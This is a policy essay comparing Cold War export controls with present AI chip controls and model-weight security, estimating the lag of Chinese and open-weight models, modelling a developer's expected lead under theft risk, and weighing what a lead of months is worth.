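Complexity protected a technology from being copied more than from being bought. In the 1950s and 1960s, Soviet industry copied entire Western weapons, including the Sidewinder air-to-air missile. By 1981, its designers were copying only the parts they needed and could make. The Defense Department expected the microelectronics gap to widen again once copying a chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections. But complexity doesn't make a machine harder to use if the buyer gets it complete and someone installs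 it.

The need for servicing helped export controls only if the supplier was willing to withhold it. A stolen supercomputer might have been of limited use, because it would not have run for long without spare parts or engineers. The milling machines also needed servicing, but their makers sent engineers to Leningrad.

Supercomputers and large engines both had few suppliers, were very complex and needed regular servicing, so these cases can't show how much each feature contributed to the delay. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have bought a supercomputer in 1978, denial kept supercomputers out for at least seven years. Controls probably added no more than a few years to the lag that Soviet factories would have had in chips anyway, and they can hardly have delayed commercial software at all.

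## How long chip controls and weight security can hold

Cold War controls protected leads of several years. American AI companies lead Chinese ones by months, so chip controls and weight security have a much shorter lead to protect. This lead is easier to measure than the Cold War ones were, because anyone can test most of the models.

### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the first closed model to reach the same score on a public index of AI tests was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

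When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model's lag was only 64 days. Twenty-nine days later the lag was 93 days, though the model had not gotten worse. The best open-weight model's lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one, so a lag measured at release is the shortest that model will ever have.

Other researchers have made similar estimates with different tests. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions, eight of them private.

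| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model against closed models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Open-weight against closed, by length of task | 4.4 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open against closed, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open against closed, private tests | 8–10 |
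| Epoch AI | Chinese against American, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |

The private tests are probably the better guide. Developers can train on published questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's scores without making it more useful. But the comparison has only about 110 data points for 17 tests, so the estimate of eight to ten months is rough.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

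Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of months. K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the leading closed model on Raschka's index, which put it three months behind.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, was 95 days behind at release but came first on a public ranking for website programming. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government testers then measured its hacking ability, partly by having it turn known software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American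 models.

All these figures compare publicly available models, but developers may have stronger unreleased ones. If Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, Moonshot would have been five months behind rather than three.

### What falling prices do to a lead

A model also loses value because the price of matching it falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

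The price of a given level of ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66 percent a quarter, and two years later it falls by 32 percent a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new ability only until competitors offer it too.

Suppose a thief steals a model that costs $1 million a month to run. A year later, at the average rate, a model of equal ability would cost about $77,000 a month. The thief could still use the stolen model, but would be better off switching to a newer one, perhaps with open weights. A stolen model is therefore worth most in its first few months.

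Because of the same trend, chip controls can limit how widely a rival uses the newest models, but they can't keep any given ability scarce for long. By the earlier estimate, serving a million chatbot users at once would take roughly 32,000 H200 chips. If better models and software cut that number even fivefold a year, 6,400 would be enough a year later. The number of chips needed probably falls more slowly than the price, because part of the 13-fold fall in price comes from lower profits and cheaper hardware.

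### Whether chip controls slow Chinese developers

For two years, Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier partly by using smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models. According to Parekh (*AI*, 2026), the US government and the American AI companies moved to cut off all three at once in November 2026.

Several Chinese companies soon reported delays. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) says flagship models at Z.AI and DeepSeek had stalled. Tencent postponed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects that interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas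 computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer interval between releases would raise the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. If every Moonshot model starts three months behind and a new one comes out every six months, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. With a new model every 12 months, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months.

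Other Chinese companies might release something better in the meantime. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers and three leading American ones. Having so many developers helps when one makes a mistake, but a chip shortage affects most of them at once.

The November reports are weaker evidence than they look. They appeared within four days of one another and seem to overlap, so they should not count as separate confirmations. The rule on remote access was only about a week old and gave existing data centres 90 days to comply, so it can hardly have deprived anyone of much computing power by then. Earlier shortages, the blocks on distillation and companies planning ahead probably explain more of the delays than the rule does. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*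 blames both the American government and American AI companies, and nobody has separated their effects. A company whose model is late may also prefer to blame Washington.

Sceptics think the controls will largely fail. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling is widespread and that developers can make up for missing chips with better methods. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. But the paper concedes that the controls seem to limit Chinese companies' computing power.

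The measured lag partly supports the sceptics. Four years after the United States introduced broad chip controls, the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind. But Chinese companies might have caught up completely without the controls. They could also still smuggle chips, rent them and distill American models, so the lag is a poor guide to what would happen if they could do none of these things.

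China's own import limits make the evidence harder to interpret, because part of the present chip shortage may be Beijing's choice. Roughly 600,000 approved H200s are held up in Hong Kong, about 70 times as many as it would take to repeat the training of Meta's largest 2024 model in about four months. Beijing could relieve much of the shortage by letting them in. It may have decided that a guaranteed market for Chinese chipmakers is worth some delay to Chinese AI developers.

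### How soon China could make its own chips

Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the American curbs reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chip development. How long the controls can work therefore depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers improve.

China started well behind the United States in AI computing power. When Konstantin Pilz and colleagues counted the world's known AI supercomputers in March 2025, about 75 percent of the combined performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China. The count covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and it grouped them by location, so it didn't attribute to China the computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

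In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had roughly four-fifths of an H200's raw speed, so 200,000 of them would match about 160,000 H200s. Nearly four times that many H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Kessler had a reason to give a low figure because he was defending the controls, and Huawei has since planned large increases. Parekh now expects China to rely mainly on Huawei if the American supply ends.

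Lithography is the hardest part to replace. Without ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, Chinese factories rely on older ones that take more steps and ruin more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

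If they are right, controls on chipmaking equipment could hold back China's best factories for several more years. Supercomputers and large jet engines, the strongest Cold War examples in favor of denial, also had very few suppliers and were very hard to copy. But a Chinese developer does not need the best chips if it can get enough slightly worse ones, so these controls may limit Chinese AI for less time than they limit Chinese chipmaking.

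### A simple model of the lead

The following calculation is only an illustration of how chip controls and weight security work together. Suppose a rival would need L months to match a new model without stealing it, and that thieves succeed at a constant monthly rate, h. The developer's lead ends after L months or at the first theft, whichever is sooner.

The chance that nobody has stolen the model by month t is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances from the start to month L gives the expected lead:

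(1 − e^(−hL)) / h

If L is 8 and h is 0.10, the chance of a theft within eight months is 55 percent and the expected lead is about 5.5 months. If better security cuts h to 0.06, the chance falls to 38 percent and the expected lead rises to about 6.4 months. The table gives the expected lead in months for other values of L and h.

| | L = 3 | L = 8 | L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.10 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
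| h = 0.06 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| No theft | 3.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

Even perfect security cannot extend the lead beyond L, because by then the rival has caught up through its own work. When the rival is close, security adds little to the lead. Cutting h from 0.10 to 0.06 adds about five days if L is 3 months, 26 days if L is 8 months, and 48 days if L is 12 months. By Raschka's measure of the gap, a developer would gain less than a week.

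Distillation and published ideas shorten L, while compute controls lengthen it. If h stays at 0.10 and distillation cuts L from 12 months to 8, the expected lead falls from 7.0 months to 5.5. Chip controls that brought L back to 12 months would recover the lost 1.5 months.

Chip controls also extend the lead more when the weights are secure, because an extra month of L helps only if nobody has stolen the model by then. At L = 8, the chance that nobody has stolen it is 45 percent if h is 0.10 and 62 percent if h is 0.06, so the extra month adds about 0.45 or 0.62 months to the expected lead. A government that spends heavily on chip controls gets less for its money if developers guard their weights poorly.

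Nobody has measured h, and there is no public record of thefts from which to estimate it, so the values here are assumptions. The observed lag may also understate L, because an undetected theft would already have shortened it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts from a model's release. If a developer first keeps the finished model secret for three months, its true lead is three months longer than outsiders think, but a thief could also take the weights during that time. The weights may be less well protected while researchers are still changing them.

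A theft does not always end a developer's lead, because the rival still needs chips to use the model widely and its own engineers to build a successor. The calculation therefore overstates the damage from theft when the rival is short of chips. It may understate the damage when an intruder stays in the network and could take the next model too. Keeping h constant also leaves out the possibility that hacking gets easier as AI improves.

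L must be calculated differently for non-state thieves. A criminal group could not build a frontier model even in eight years, so L has to be the time until somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. That time is now about three months for general ability, but K3's test results suggest it may be much longer for hacking.

The calculation's biggest omission is AI that speeds up AI research. It treats L as fixed, but the lead could grow with each generation if the leading model helps its developer build the next one faster. A rival that steals that model and has enough chips to run it would also speed up its own research. The theft would then affect later generations of models, so the expected lead on one model would be too narrow a measure.

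### Whether SL5 will be ready in time

Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, by 2028 or 2029. They have in mind attackers who could assign the equivalent of 1,000 people to one operation for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of anything public.

The draft's main use for SL5 is at a company close to fully automating its AI research. The draft cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously. The draft dates from March 2026, so the early end of Amodei's range is now months away. If Amodei is right, the models most in need of SL5 could arrive up to two years before anyone can provide it. Both forecasts come from companies with an interest in promoting AI, but even if the models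 arrive a year later than forecast, there would be little time to spare.

Developers have to start before the need is obvious, because some of the work takes years. The buildings need shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that admit one person at a time, both of which are difficult to add to a working data centre. Getting suitable chips is even harder. SL5 calls for processors that protect a model even if an intruder controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and commercial chips are generally not built to resist someone with physical access. Chipmakers settle these features years before a chip goes on sale, so developers have to ask for them early.

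Nevo proposes building the facilities in stages, starting with a feasibility study, then small prototypes that run finished models, and only then full-scale centres. A prototype could protect a model whose importance became clear only after training, but it could not train its successor.

Under the draft standard, a company that had prepared for SL5 could still take six months to switch it on. Suppose L is 8 months, h is 0.10, and a company decides it needs SL5 on the day it finishes a model. Even if SL5 stopped all theft once it was on, it would protect only the last two months and add about three days to the expected lead. If SL5 were already in place that day, the company could expect the full eight months, about two and a half more than without it. The company therefore has to decide before training ends, and preferably before it starts.

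Chip controls may slow China most in the years before its chipmakers have their own advanced lithography, perhaps by 2030, but for much of that time frontier models will have weaker protection than SL5. Developers can still reduce the risk of theft with SL4 measures, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, which do not require a new kind of building.

### What a lead of months is worth

People who think a lead of months could be decisive mostly expect AI to automate research. Thiergart and colleagues think models that can do this could lead to "rapid recursive improvement", with large economic and geopolitical effects. If AI let the leading developer work five times as fast, a six-month head start would be worth two and a half years of ordinary research. By the time a rival matched the leader's starting point, the leader might have a far more capable model.

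That argument depends on how much AI can speed up research when chips are limited. Researchers have to run experiments as well as think of them, and large training runs still take months. If chips became the bottleneck, the speed-up might be closer to twofold than fivefold, and six months would yield only a year's worth of normal progress. A leader with many more chips than its rival would still benefit more, which supports compute controls as well as weight security.

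Chatham House argues that a country benefits from AI by getting it into wide use, and that this matters as much as having the best model first. This suggests that a delay of a few months matters little, because companies take time to change how they work and armed forces take longer. A four-month delay in getting a model would hardly affect an army that updates its weapons every five to ten years, as the Soviet one did. The argument is convincing for most of the economy but less so for hacking, because an intelligence service can start using a better model on the day it gets one.

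A short lead is worth money to AI companies. Interconnects points out that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models keep improving. The best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible, while open models make older tasks cheaper. On this view, a developer stays ahead by repeatedly gaining a short lead. Theft would hurt most if it let a competitor match each new model within weeks, before the developer had earned much from it.

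Others value weight security mainly because it prevents misuse. Lisa Thiergart, who directs the SL5 Task Force, wants to keep unsafe models away from malicious states and other groups, and to buy time for researchers to learn how to keep AI under human control (Foresight Institute, *Lisa Thiergart*). Neither aim requires the United States to beat China. An attacker who steals a model that can break into hospital computers is dangerous even if a rival state already has a better model.

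A delay of months can help here because defenders can use it to repair flaws. Suppose they get the new model first and each month repair a fifth of the remaining flaws it can find. They will have repaired 36 percent after two months and 74 percent after six, so an attacker who gets the same model after six months has far fewer flaws left to exploit. The benefit depends on defenders getting early access and installing the repairs, which many small organisations are slow to do.

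The case for weight security against misuse needs no forecast of automated research, but it covers only abilities that open-weight models still lack.
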